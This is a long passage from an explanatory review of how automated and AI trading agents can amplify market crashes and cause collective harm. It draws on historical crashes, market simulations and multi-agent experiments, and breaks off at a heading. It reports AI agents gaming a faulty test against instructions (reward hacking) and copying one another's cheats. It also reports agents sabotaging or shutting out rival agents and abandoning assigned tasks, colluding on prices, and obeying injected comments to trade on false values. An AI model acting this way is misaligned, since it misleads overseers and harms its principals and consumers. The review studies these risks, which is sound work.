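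Researchers found that prices at different venues moved apart shortly before the Flash Crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. At the widest point, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. In a liquid market, arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap almost at once. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, a 2012 study by Ananth Madhavan, supports part of this account. According to the CFA Institute's summary, the fragmentation of trading across venues was important in explaining which prices moved most.

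The E-mini traded in only one place, so fragmentation can't explain why so few buyers remained there. It could explain why arbitrageurs didn't bring in demand from other markets. But they may have stopped trading because conditions were already dangerous, in which case the crisis caused their withdrawal, which then made the crisis worse. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

CME Group also argued that the weakness was in the stock market. Between about 2:45 and 2:50, the E-mini's price range within a minute was at times only 20% of SPY's, which CME took as a sign that its own market was deeper. CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The figures also come largely from after the pause, when the E-mini had already steadied, so they are weak evidence of where the fall began.

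### Sarao's spoofing

In 2015, the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. Sarao was *spoofing*, which means he placed orders he intended to cancel. The exchange publishes how many contracts are offered for sale at each of the ten nearest prices. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them as the market moved, so that they were visible but unlikely to trade. Other traders' programs could respond to these orders by lowering their own prices, which let Sarao profit. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established that the manipulation was deliberate but not whether it caused the crash.

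Experts for the government argued that large imbalances in waiting orders significantly affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this on several days of data. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied. But they found little or no relationship between such orders and later price movements, and any effect was minuscule. The timing also weakens the government's case, because by the CFTC's own account, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

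Neither point rules out that Sarao contributed. Some programs may have read the distant orders and left the market because of them, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this afterwards. They also suggest that the market was so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. Sarao's orders might then have been a "but-for" cause, one without which the crash would not have happened, but so might many innocent trades. Similarly, removing any of several people would have stopped Granovetter's riot.

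Sarao intended to cheat other traders through small price movements, but he did not intend the flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that his spoofing would have such an effect. Nobody else seems to have wanted a crash either, so it counts as harm that nobody intended.

It is less clear that nobody directed the programs. Spoofing steers other people's programs with false information, so if the government's theory were right, one person would have partly directed them. The evidence for that theory is weak, and the large sale explains much more of the imbalance. Still, the café is a clearer example of harm that nobody directed, because every viewer could have acted honestly and the result would have been the same.

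### A shared rule in 1987 and shared holdings in 2007

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using *portfolio insurance*, a rule for selling as prices fall to keep a fund's value from dropping below a chosen minimum.

In a simplified version, a fund worth $100 million sets a minimum value of $80 million and keeps three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is worth $94 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares. The fund holds $54 million, so it must sell $12 million. One fund can do this without affecting the market, but if many funds do it, their sales push prices down and they all have to sell again.

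The presidential task force that investigated the crash, chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated in 1988 that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares. On the day of the crash, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of futures trading excluding the exchange's own floor traders. The task force also found that other traders knew the insurers would have to sell and sold ahead of them.

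Investigators of the 1987 crash knew the rule the insurers were following, so they had better evidence of why traders sold than investigators had in 2010. It is less clear how much of the fall the rule caused. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* and found that all of them fell that month. The US fall was the fifth smallest in local currency, although portfolio insurance was much more common there than elsewhere. Portfolio insurance probably made the American crash faster and deeper, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of a worldwide fall.

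Many *quantitative funds*, which use statistical models to pick shares, lost large amounts between 7 and 9 August 2007. The losses barely showed in the market as a whole, and the main US indices rose on two of the three days. These funds typically bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. Different companies built the models, but the models often selected the same shares.

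Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and closing its bets against other shares raised their prices. Any fund with similar holdings lost money on both kinds of bet. Many had borrowed to enlarge their bets, so they had to sell too, which caused losses at other funds.

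Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they calculated what a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners would have earned at public prices. It would have lost 6.85% over those three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth. The quick rebound fits a forced sale better than bad news about the companies, because bad news would have kept prices down. This evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo presented the forced-sale account as a hypothesis.

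If this explanation is right, overlapping holdings and borrowed money were enough to cause the funds' losses in 2007, even without a shared selling rule. A regulator who compared the funds' programs might have found few similarities and missed the danger, which would have been visible only in a list of their holdings. In 1987, by contrast, the portfolio insurers' shared rule would have been dangerous even if they had owned different shares.

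### Automated selling in 2026

*Volatility-control funds* follow a rule similar to portfolio insurance, holding more shares when prices are calm and fewer when prices swing widely. *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026), a trade-press article based on a Reuters report of 1 October, described a typical fund with a 10% annual volatility target and about 88% of its money in shares. If such a fund sets its allocation by dividing its target by the market's recent volatility, 88% implies market volatility of about 11%. If that volatility rose to 25%, the fund would cut its allocation to 40%. Barclays estimated that even a mildly bad market could lead these funds to sell more than $100 billion of shares.

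Markets did become turbulent, with the Nasdaq 100 index moving by 3% to 6% a day. The funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and 25 November, as wider price swings triggered further sales, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

The funds sold, as the rule predicts, but the reported amount is doubtful. The earlier article put their total assets at $300–500 billion, so they would have had to sell nearly all their shares, or more than they owned, unless they had borrowed heavily or the two figures cover different funds. It is also unclear how much the selling contributed to the swings. Hedgeweek also mentions rising trade tensions and uncertainty about the value of AI companies. Measuring the effect of the selling would take a reconstruction from trading records like the one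 for 2010.

Volatility-control funds follow a formula, which doesn't require an AI agent. No published investigation has yet traced a market crash to agents built on language models. This is only weak evidence that such agents have played no part in one, because records like those from 2010 identify the account behind a trade but not the kind of software that made the decision. Investigators would need the trading firms' own logs to determine that.

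## Simulated markets with language-model traders

To study how language models would behave in a crash, researchers have built simulated markets for them to trade in. The researcher sets the true value of a share and can measure how far the agents push the price away from it. The researcher can also rerun the same day with one thing changed, which investigators of the 6 May 2010 crash could not do. But the researcher must decide in advance how prices respond to orders, what news the agents read and who else is trading, and several of the main results depend on those decisions.

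### How alike the models trade

Ross and colleagues began by testing whether models trade alike outside any market. They gave seven language models 64 descriptions of trading situations, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model placed an order five times for every description, and the researchers averaged the five orders.

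Some agreement between traders just reflects competence, so the researchers subtracted each model's response to the gap between price and value and compared what was left. Among the 21 possible pairs of models, the remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models were more capable. This held whether general capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test or by people's votes in head-to-head comparisons. Whether the two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

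Ross and colleagues infer that using models from more providers would not remove the main source of correlation, but the test is too small to support much confidence in that inference. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. The test also compares different models, so it does not cover the most obvious form of monoculture, in which many customers use the same model.

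The link with capability is uncertain too. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one weak model that answers almost at random could lower six correlations and create much of the pattern. The remainders are not necessarily mistakes. Two models that both buy slightly more after reading a favourable analyst will look correlated, but they may be using good information. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness in each model's orders, so single orders would probably be less correlated than these averages.

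### What shared false news does

The same researchers then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, the AI traders all used the same model and saw an imperfect estimate of this value. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

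As AI traders replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and value shrank with each of three models. In markets with only AI traders, the gap averaged about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that placed larger orders in response to a gap closed it more fully. Acting alike helped here because the agents agreed on something roughly true.

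In a further experiment, every agent read eight comments each round stating that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on the lower figure. If the true value is $120, the lower figure is about $92 to $96, so an agent that accepts the comments sells at a market price of $100 when it should buy. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Sonnet moved the price towards the true value with 42% of its orders, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With generic, mixed comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

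The most capable of the three models did worst, but there were only three runs for each setting. The result may also partly reflect obedience, since the comments contained an instruction. Nobody in this market could correct the error, because the other traders acted at random. In a real market, investors who had not read the comments, or did not believe them, could profit by buying the underpriced share. The five-to-sevenfold figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

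Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that a single fake headline could crash a simulated market. They first tested three newer models, and each sold its whole position in response to the headline. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a technology company, in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as these models. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived close together. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs.

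Someone who plants a fake headline intends harm, so the crash is not purely accidental. But an honest error in a widely used news feed would reach the agents in the same way.

### Automatic risk rules and market-wide selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI assistants that manage ordinary clients' savings. The assistants follow fixed rules instead of using language models, so simulating 3,000 of them over several years takes little computing power. They hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies. Share prices are based on real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, plus the effect of the assistants' own trades.

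Each assistant predicts which shares will do well and moves the client's money towards them. It updates these choices only when the client chats with it, which happens more often after large market moves. Separately, software checks every client's risk daily. Half of the assistants reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them when the client's losses pass 15%. Both rules resemble the portfolio insurance rules of 1987.

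The views have a part common to all models, a part specific to the provider and a part specific to the client. With very many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is:

1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers. H measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of providers' market shares, and equals 1 for a monopoly. Kohli sets h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives about 2.0. Even if clients were spread over an unlimited number of providers, the result would be only 3.5.

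These inputs are rough. Kohli took ρ from Ross and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm that models behave alike. H comes from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of it, not from how much money each provider's models manage. h is an assumption, and if it were 0.8, the effective number would be about six.

Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day fall in the overall market, caused by the assistants, that only 1% of periods exceed. When assistants managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%, and it did not increase as clients moved to a single provider.

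This is because an assistant that favours one share usually sells another to buy it. A shared view therefore pushes some prices up and others down, and the index hardly moves, much as the quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 barely showed in the wider market. The whole market falls only when many assistants reduce their total holdings together, which the risk rules make them do. Kohli compared the assistants with conventional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly, on different days. The assistants, which checked risk daily and traded at once, caused roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling.

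The result could still be a product of the price-impact rule that Kohli chose. In the model, prices move with the square root of outstanding orders, so four times as much selling only doubles the fall. Suppose assistants with a shared view buy 9 units of share A and sell 9 of share B. A rises by 3, B falls by 3, and the average is unchanged. The risk rules then trigger sales of 7 units of each. A now has net purchases of 2 and is up by 1.4, while B has net sales of 16 and is down by 4, so the average has fallen by 1.3. Without the earlier switch from B to A, both shares would have fallen by 2.6. Under this rule, shared views can therefore soften a market-wide fall.

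If price moves were proportional to orders, the average would fall by 7 in both cases. When Kohli also ran the simulation that way, the softening effect largely disappeared, but concentration still did not make extreme selling worse. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the square-root rule.

Other findings depend on the assumption that prices move with the square root of the amount sold. Extreme selling grew approximately with the square root of the assistants' share of the market, which mostly restates that assumption. The square-root rule also stops selling from spiralling. With proportional price moves and a risk rule for every assistant, extreme selling rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the assistants' market share went from 5% to 20%. In a version where buyers retreated especially sharply during market stress, one of three simulated economies collapsed. The flash crash of 2010 showed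 that buyers can disappear when prices fall.

### Where the studies agree and clash

In both papers, false information is dangerous when all the agents receive it. Kohli gave assistants misleadingly pessimistic signals for five days. When the signals reached every provider's models, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether clients were concentrated or spread evenly over ten providers. When they reached only one provider, the market fell by about 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. Having more providers therefore limits the damage from one provider's error, but not from an error they all share.

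Ross and colleagues treat correlation between models as a central cause of systemic risk, but in Kohli's simulation it has little to do with falls in the index. Much of this disagreement about market-wide selling comes from the number of different stocks agents can trade. In a market with one stock, agents with the same pessimistic view can only sell it for cash. Kohli's agents can choose from 20 stocks and have a target for how much of each client's money to keep in stocks overall, so they mostly swap one stock for another.

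The better model depends on what real assistants agree about. Kohli's model fits better if they all decide that one chipmaker is overpriced, but the one-share market may be more accurate if they all decide that the whole stock market is. Neither study put language models in a market with many shares, so we can't tell from them which model is the better guide.

The location of the selling rule also matters. Kohli puts it in software separate from the language model. But Wang and Saxena simulated 400 agents whose model itself tended to sell when prices fell, and these agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3% without any fake news. If assistants leave such decisions to the language model, those that share a model also share a risk rule, so the number of providers could affect market-wide selling after all.

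Kohli concludes that shared models cause crowding in individual shares. When assistants acted more boldly on their views, the most extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to about 4.9%, while market-wide selling hardly changed. However, switching to ten equal providers changed those single-share moves by +1% in the cautious version and −3% in the bold one, neither distinguishable from zero. Tailoring views to each client worked better, reducing shares' extreme moves relative to the market by 10–15%. These results are decent evidence that acting on shared views causes crowding, but much weaker evidence that adding providers would prevent it.

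### Remedies and a warning index

Kohli tested remedies by rerunning the same simulated economies and changing only the remedy. The clients, views and background prices stayed the same, so differences in the results come from the remedy rather than luck.

| Change | Effect on extreme market-wide selling |
| --- | --- |
| Spread trades over five days | −24% |
| Give assistants varied risk-rule settings | −52% |
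| Limit the assistants' total daily trading after it passes 20% of market volume | −35% |
| All three of the above | −63% |
| Spread clients over ten equal providers | About 0% |
| Tailor views much more to each client | +6% |
| Add a large amount of random noise to each assistant's views | +12% |

Varied settings help because assistants with different volatility targets do not all sell on the same day. Varying the settings worked best against volatility rules, cutting extreme selling by 65%. It made no clear difference against rules triggered by a client's losses, but spreading trades over several days cut extreme selling under those rules by 34%. With all three remedies, the trading limit applied on 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when it was the only remedy.

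The combined remedy reduced extreme selling by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. But the other investors in the model do not adapt. Real traders who knew the assistants would be selling for five days could sell before them, as traders did with the portfolio insurers in 1987. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could change the results in either direction.

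The remedies seem most useful in fast crashes. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, assistants managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and by 2.5 points with them. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the assistants slightly raised the market's lowest point because they sold early and bought again before the bottom.

A regulator can't see every assistant's rules, so Kohli proposes a *fragility index* based on totals:

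Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

In this formula, s is the typical size of the assistants' combined daily net trading relative to market volume, σ is the market's daily volatility, Y measures how strongly trades move prices, and κ measures how much the assistants' selling leads to further selling. Platforms could supply the totals without revealing any client's trades, by combining their figures in encrypted form and adding a little random noise.

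Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with random settings, using the first half of each five-year run to forecast extreme selling in the second half. Kohli fitted the forecast on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80, where it explained 56% of the variation (R² = 0.56). The assistants' market share explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. The average error was 0.39 percentage points, large compared with a median outcome of 0.87%. The index therefore seems better at ranking markets by risk than at predicting the size of a fall.

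Leaving out κ did not change the accuracy, so this test provides no evidence that measuring feedback improves the forecast. The 80 economies were new to the forecast, but they came from the same simulator, whose square-root price rule the index also assumes. The result shows that the index works if Kohli's model of the market is roughly right.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Agents can also harm other investors without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two speculators who know an asset's true value before everyone else. The speculators are simple learning algorithms, not language models, and they cannot communicate.

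Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit that either of two speculators buys raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a unit, or $16 each. If they bought only 3 units each, each would make $18. But a speculator who expects the other to buy 3 can make $20.25 by buying 4.5, so restraint seems unlikely to last without an agreement.

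Each algorithm keeps a table of scores, one for every order size in every situation. After each trade, it replaces the relevant score with 99% of the old score plus 1% of a new estimate, which combines the profit just made with the value of the next situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. In 1,000 runs for each market setting, average profits settled between the competitive level and what a perfect cartel would earn.

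The algorithms sustained restrained trading in two ways. One was a form of punishment, which they learned when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset. If the price strayed too far from the level that restrained trading would produce, both algorithms traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable.

When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order lost money through bad luck, the algorithm gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so the score was never corrected. Scores inflated by good luck did get corrected, because the algorithm kept repeating those orders. Over time, this bias eliminated bold strategies. Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In both cases, other investors lose out because trading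 becomes more expensive and prices reflect less of what the speculators know.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected to calling this collusion. He pointed out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the researchers rule out any "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection is strongest for the learning flaw, where neither algorithm is responding to the other's restraint. But it doesn't affect the finding about profits, and *tacit* collusion needs no agreement.

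A more serious doubt is whether real algorithms would have time to learn this. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle, which is about eight months to 1,600 years of nonstop trading at one trade a second. A company could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but the algorithm would then learn to hold back with simulated rivals, and real ones might behave differently. The speculators in the main experiments also all used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

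Their follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), comes closer to a crash. It gives the algorithms the ability to plan ahead and adds investors who buy because prices are rising. The algorithms learn to buy together, let these investors push the price higher, and then sell to them. This is difficult to sustain without an agreement, since each algorithm gains by selling first once the bubble is large, but they manage it when enough investors follow the trend. Nobody instructed them to create bubbles, so this would be market manipulation that no person intended.

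### Evidence from real trading

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that laboratory results should carry over to real markets better for algorithms than for people, because an algorithm is unaware of being in a laboratory. But a learning algorithm's behavior also depends on its surroundings, and a market with two speculators trading one asset is much simpler than a stock exchange. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which market participants use which algorithms, so they cannot directly check whether the results carry over.

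The closest thing to a check on the simulations is Meng and Chen's study of US institutional investors' filings, which estimates a correlation of about 0.6 between the signals of investors who use AI, broadly in line with the simulations. But Meng and Chen base their estimate that about 70% of investors use AI on how similar investors' holdings have become. Holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same large technology companies, and this method could count that convergence as AI adoption. Most of the filings also predate trading agents built on language models.

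Better data may soon come from brokerages. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. A broker with that many accounts could compare the agents' orders directly to see whether they sell together when prices fall, and whether agents that share a model do so more than others.

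## Laboratory experiments with groups of AI agents

The agents in the simulated markets could do little except buy and sell. Researchers have also given groups of agents more open-ended tasks, such as writing software, sharing a server or running a shop, and recorded how the agents affected one another. But one team usually sets up all the agents in an experiment, often with the same model and instructions, so they resemble one another more than agents set up by unrelated people would.

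### Sameness

Several of these experiments come from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each agent could give almost any name to its *branch*, a separate line of work where programmers usually make their changes, but 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

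When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group that had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents in this group could talk to one another.

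These are striking examples rather than measured rates, and Anthropic reports no comparison with people or with a mixture of models. Thirty programmers given the same instructions might also settle on a few obvious branch names. The story titles are harder to explain that way, because nothing in the task suggested a cartographer.

### Overloading a shared resource

Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

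We can't tell from the ratio how many jobs the flood of requests kept out. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, agents that sent requests more slowly would have got no more work done. Anthropic reports neither the system's capacity nor a run with slower requests, so this is good evidence that agents will flood a queue but weak evidence about how much work this prevents.

A more controlled test comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of 15 kinds of group failure led from the University of Notre Dame, with a co-author at Microsoft Research. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. Otherwise, each agent got:

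request × (20 / total requests)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others still ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Under this rule an agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do, so the design guarantees an overload among purely selfish agents.

Huang and colleagues told some agents to put avoiding overload ahead of their own work, and gave others both goals without ranking them. Both groups wasted less than agents told to put their own work first, but neither avoided overload completely, even though the agents received a report on total use after every round. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

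Agents that reason alike can make crowding worse. In the El Farol bar problem, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. If they all reason the same way, they either all expect a quiet evening and go, or all expect a crowd and stay home. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple rules did.

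Variety and intelligence don't always help groups of agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson had seven small models from three families compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. With plenty of capacity, mixing the models and letting them learn cut overload almost to zero, but Johnson warns that such improvements can make matters worse when capacity is short. The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's agents. However, tests with larger models suggest the same. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language-model agents in an earlier study failed to preserve a renewable resource, and stronger reasoning has not reliably produced cooperation.

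### Conflict

To see what agents do when their instructions clash, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic set up the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, giving the agents four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent shut the others out or did not end. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

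Things can go wrong before agents reach a truce. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later reversed this and made peace. A truce can also be bad for the principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned task.

This test is closer than most to the case of separate principals, because the three agents had different goals and nobody wanted them to fight. But all three had extensive control over the same machine, which is rare for agents that belong to strangers.

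### Spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that agents copy one another's bad behaviour. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

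In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which would explain both the teammate's cheat and the later ones. Vaid controlled for this by planting cheats in the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96%. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

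The effect is still large, but 44% is a high starting point for a model that rarely cheated alone. Vaid found that the high rate was explained by a single sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68 without it. Much of the cheating therefore came from the shared instructions rather than from copying teammates.

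These figures also give the agents' thresholds, which Granovetter found hard to measure in people. About 44% of the Luna agents had a threshold of zero and another 52% had a threshold of one, so a single visible cheat was enough to make nearly the whole group cheat. The Terra agents were more resistant, and about a third stayed honest even after seeing three accepted cheats.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Perhaps agents take an accepted cheat as permission and can learn a method even from a rejected one. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

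Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, the share of cheaters had risen from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so the evidence for spread through networks comes from a single problem.

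The model matters too, but it is unclear which models are safest. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

Agents can also ignore good evidence because of what the group believes. Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17–36% of the time. Most groups failed even though their agents could discuss their reasons, unlike agents in an informational cascade, who leave evidence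 unused because they see only one another's choices.

Such influence is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Anderson points out that the agents in OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity test probably would not have found the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

### Pricing

Huang and colleagues define tacit collusion as a situation in which sellers together earn more than they would under competition, and no seller can gain by breaking away because the others would respond. This definition doesn't require an agreement, but competition law generally does.

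Research on software that colludes in this way largely goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They simulated two sellers that used the same kind of learning algorithm as the speculators in Dou and colleagues' trading study. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the sellers reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price.

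These algorithms need long and costly training, which made it doubtful that companies would use them. Language models don't need that training, so in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. Each agent received both companies' prices and its own sales, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, or that their rival was a computer program. If a product costs 1 to make, competition in this market leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.92.

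Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. When the instructions repeatedly emphasized profit, the two companies earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower, but still averaged 1.69, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. When the researchers reran the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

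To find out why, the researchers returned to points in the finished runs and replaced the agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because the researchers changed the plans and observed the effect on prices.

Anthropic's pricing game had three to eight sellers with the same wholesale price. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is explicit rather than tacit collusion. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how high the prices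 were.

In a smaller test by Huang and colleagues, three sellers could send one another public messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five with both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Lee ran markets with four sellers, using small, cheap models from four providers. Each combination was run 20 times. In the table, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist.

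| Sellers in the market | Average share of the monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly level, where many customers stopped buying. In four of the Gemini runs, the sellers got stuck at their opening price of 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half the competitive profit. In both cases, customers overpaid because of the agents' poor pricing, not successful collusion.

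The profitable markets may also not have met the second condition for tacit collusion. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices only about a fifth of the time. If three sellers charged 2.05 and the fourth dropped to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit that round would rise from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices may have stayed high because sellers didn't try hard to take their rivals' customers, rather than because the threat of retaliation deterred them. In Fish and colleagues' market, by contrast, agents responded to a rival's price cut with lower prices over several rounds. Customers pay too much in either case, but a new seller willing to undercut would have an easier time in Lee's markets.

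The best field comparison comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found, as Lee reports, that margins in places with two competitors rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software simply helped a station find a more profitable price, a single adopter's margins should have risen too. The pattern suggests that the programs' responses to each other raised margins. The stations chose when to adopt, so other changes could explain part of the rise, but those changes would have to affect places with two adopters and not places with one. The study concerns older pricing software, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be with language models.

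### How far the results carry over

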